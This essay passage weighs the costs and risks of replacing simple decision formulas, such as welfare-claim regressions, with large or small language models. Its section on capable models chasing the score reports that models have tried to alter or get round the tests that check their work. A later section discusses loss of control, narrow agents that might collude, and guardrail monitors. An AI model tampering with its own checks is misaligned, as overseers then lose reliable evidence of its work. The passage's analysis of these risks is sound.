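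Belcak and colleagues have ties to Nvidia. They give Nvidia addresses for comments, and some of the models and software they cite as evidence are Nvidia products, though they say the views are their own. Nvidia sells chips for running both large and small models, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would suit it better. Belcak and colleagues also accept that a large shared service may be cheaper to run than a specialised one that is often idle, and say "the jury is still out" on this.

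Tests in 2026 have mostly supported the claim about cost, but only where developers adapted the small model to its job. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) tried three small models on seven business tasks. The models often performed poorly in software designed for a large model. Once the researchers adapted that software, agents built on small models could do many routine tasks about as well as those built on large models, for 90 per cent less.

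*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) likewise reports that small models usually fail at narrow commercial tasks without extra training. Wang trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 11,600 decisions that GPT-5.4-nano, an OpenAI model, made in real use. The trained model's decisions matched the recorded ones about 91 per cent of the time. When Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano the same prompts again, its new decisions matched the earlier ones only 73 per cent of the time.

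Inconsistency on that scale would be a serious problem in a welfare office. If a model decided claims this way, more than a quarter of claimants might get a different answer by applying again with the same papers. An auditor would also find it hard to say what the system's policy was. A regression always gives the same score to the same facts, so an auditor can change one fact and see exactly what difference it makes. (Developers can make language models more consistent, and a result for one model on one task may not apply to others.)

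Agreeing with GPT-5.4-nano doesn't make the small model accurate, though. If GPT-5.4-nano regularly misjudged people with irregular hours, a model trained to match its decisions would learn to do the same. The small model would also be close to a simple optimiser, since its training rewards agreement with past decisions regardless of the reasons for them.

Other results suggest that small models will take over only some of the work. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) examined a home-automation system already in use to see which kinds of model call a smaller model could handle. It reports a 28 per cent saving on hosted models with no loss in task success. Larger models were not always better, and the best choice varied with the kind of call. When the system operated a device, its failures came from too much or too little confidence rather than from inaccuracy, which suggests that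 accuracy alone does not justify giving such a system authority.

Small models have more trouble with long and varied tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested them on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. One model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on its first attempt 55.1 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, but 31.5 per cent on a harder set.

A large model can also delegate work to a smaller one and stay in charge. In *Delegent* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol passed easy parts of programming tasks to a model with 27 billion parameters and read everything it produced before accepting it. The pair solved as many tasks as the large model did alone, and the large model's bill fell to a third, though that figure excludes the cost of running the small model on local hardware.

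### What 100 million decisions cost

None of these experiments included a regression, which is far cheaper than even a small language model. Suppose a company makes 100 million decisions a year and a model has to read 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each one. That is 100 billion tokens. If a large model costs $4 per million input tokens, the company will pay $400,000 before the model writes anything. Wang puts small models at 5 to 40 times cheaper. For the regression, suppose that a rented computer costs $1 an hour and scores 10,000 cases a second, so that it finishes the year's work in under three hours. (The volume, the $4 price and the computer's cost and speed are assumptions.)

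| | Cost per decision | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.4 cents | $400,000 |
| Small model, 5 times cheaper | 0.08 cents | $80,000 |
| Small model, 40 times cheaper | 0.01 cents | $10,000 |
| Regression | almost nothing | about $3 |

Output can cost more than input. If the large model writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each decision at an assumed $20 per million, that adds 1 cent per decision and raises the bill to $1.4 million. An agent that takes many steps costs even more. In an example from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.22 per query. At that price, 100 million decisions would cost $22 million, and an adapted small model at 8 per cent of that price would still cost $1.76 million.

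The cost gap rules out general-purpose AI when each decision is worth very little. If choosing a better advert earns a website 0.1 cents, it would lose money by spending 0.4 cents on the choice. Simple optimisers are therefore likely to survive in advertising and in ranking social media posts. They are also likely to survive in jobs such as screening card payments, which need an almost instant answer. Wang also reports that the cost of running the most capable models has been rising while small models have stayed cheap, so the gap may not close soon.

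Token prices are too low to give welfare offices a reason to keep their formulas. At 0.4 cents each, 100,000 claims a year would cost $400 in input tokens, compared with $2.1 million for clerks' decisions at the earlier invented rate of $21 each. Even for a large model that read 50 times as much about every claimant, the input tokens would cost only $20,000 a year.

More accurate decisions can make up for the large model's extra cost. If each mistake costs the organisation $100, as in the earlier review example, the large model recovers its extra 0.4 cents per decision by preventing one more mistake in every 25,000 decisions. If the organisation bears none of the harm, no improvement in accuracy will recover the extra cost.

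A small model also has fixed costs. Suppose training, testing and maintaining one costs $100,000 a year, and it is 40 times cheaper to run than the large model. The saving is 0.39 cents per decision, so the company needs about 26 million decisions a year to break even. A company that makes fewer would spend less by renting the large model. General-purpose AI is therefore most likely to replace simple optimisers in small organisations that never had enough cases to justify their own program. These organisations still have to test the large model and check its work, which can cost far more than the tokens.

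### When a capable model still chases the score

Replacing a simple optimiser with a model that understands the task would prevent some failures. A model told to find the patients in greatest need might detect that spending understates the needs of a very sick woman who rarely sees a doctor. But no model could have inferred from HMRC's flight bookings that a child had a seizure at the departure gate. The government continued Robodebt after a tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases, so the obstacle there wasn't a lack of understanding. And if an insurer profits from wrong denials, a model that understands what the insurer wants could make matters worse.

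Understanding a purpose also doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies the objective its developers set. The shortfall has three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent the best possible solution exactly. Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a limited sample of the world. For example, a program trained to recognise insects in photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when an insect sits on a plate. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best version of the model. These errors would exist even if the objective were perfect, and it usually isn't, because developers can't write down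 everything they want.

Goodhart's law can then apply, meaning that a measure stops being a good guide to what people wanted once they push hard enough on it. As an invented example, suppose that *x* is the amount of optimisation, the measured score is 10*x* and the real benefit is 10*x* − *x*². Both rise until *x* = 5. The benefit then falls to zero at *x* = 10 while the score doubles from 50 to 100, so someone who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

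Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their proof that some error always remains is convincing, but it doesn't show that the error is large. Whether a small error leads to disaster depends on how it behaves under strong optimisation, and they say only that disaster is plausibly the normal result. The three errors affect a regression just as much, so they are no reason to prefer simple systems on accuracy.

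A capable model has more ways to raise the score than a simple one. A regression can only score some claims higher than others, while an agent with access to a computer may be able to interfere with the scoring itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a leading developer had seen one model try this by 2024, without success. Developers and outside testers have reported similar behaviour in stronger models in 2025 and 2026, including altering or getting round the tests meant to check their work.

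Many of these reports come from stress tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model would cheat while processing benefit claims. But they do show that a model with a better understanding of the task may still try to maximise its score.

### Narrow systems as the safer choice

Bengio and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the replacement argument. They worry mainly that people will lose control of very capable AI, and they argue that a system poses that danger only if it has intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act on the world. Removing any one of these would prevent most of the risk. Their main proposal is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, but they also discuss narrow agents. Developers can train such an agent on data for one task and restrict its actions to that task, such as driving a car or running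 laboratory equipment.

They claim only that people might operate these narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' abilities make the risk small enough. Some risk remains, and several narrow systems might collude.

A program that ranks benefit claims passes this test easily, since it has very little intelligence and can act only through the office that installed it, but it can still cut off thousands of honest claimants. Bengio and colleagues show that a narrow system is unlikely to escape human control, whereas the dumb-optimiser risk concerns systems that people could control but don't. Their most useful advice for a welfare office is to restrict what the system can do. If the program can recommend an interview but not stop a payment, most of the danger to claimants is gone, however crude the formula. Replacing the formula with a general agent that can also write to employers and change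 records would give the office a system that understands more but has many more ways to do harm.

An office can also combine the two kinds of system. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a trustworthy AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail they want doesn't exist yet, but an office could try a modest version now. A large model could check the claims flagged by a regression for innocent explanations, such as irregular hours, and send those cases to an investigator before anyone stopped a payment. If it read 20,000 tokens about each of 2,000 flagged claims, the input would cost $160 at $4 per million tokens.

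Catalini and colleagues worry that similar AI systems share blind spots, but this applies less here because a regression and a language model work very differently. The language model could still miss cases, and it should not be able to approve a suspension by itself. The check costs only $160, but it is worth buying only if the office wants to find its mistakes.
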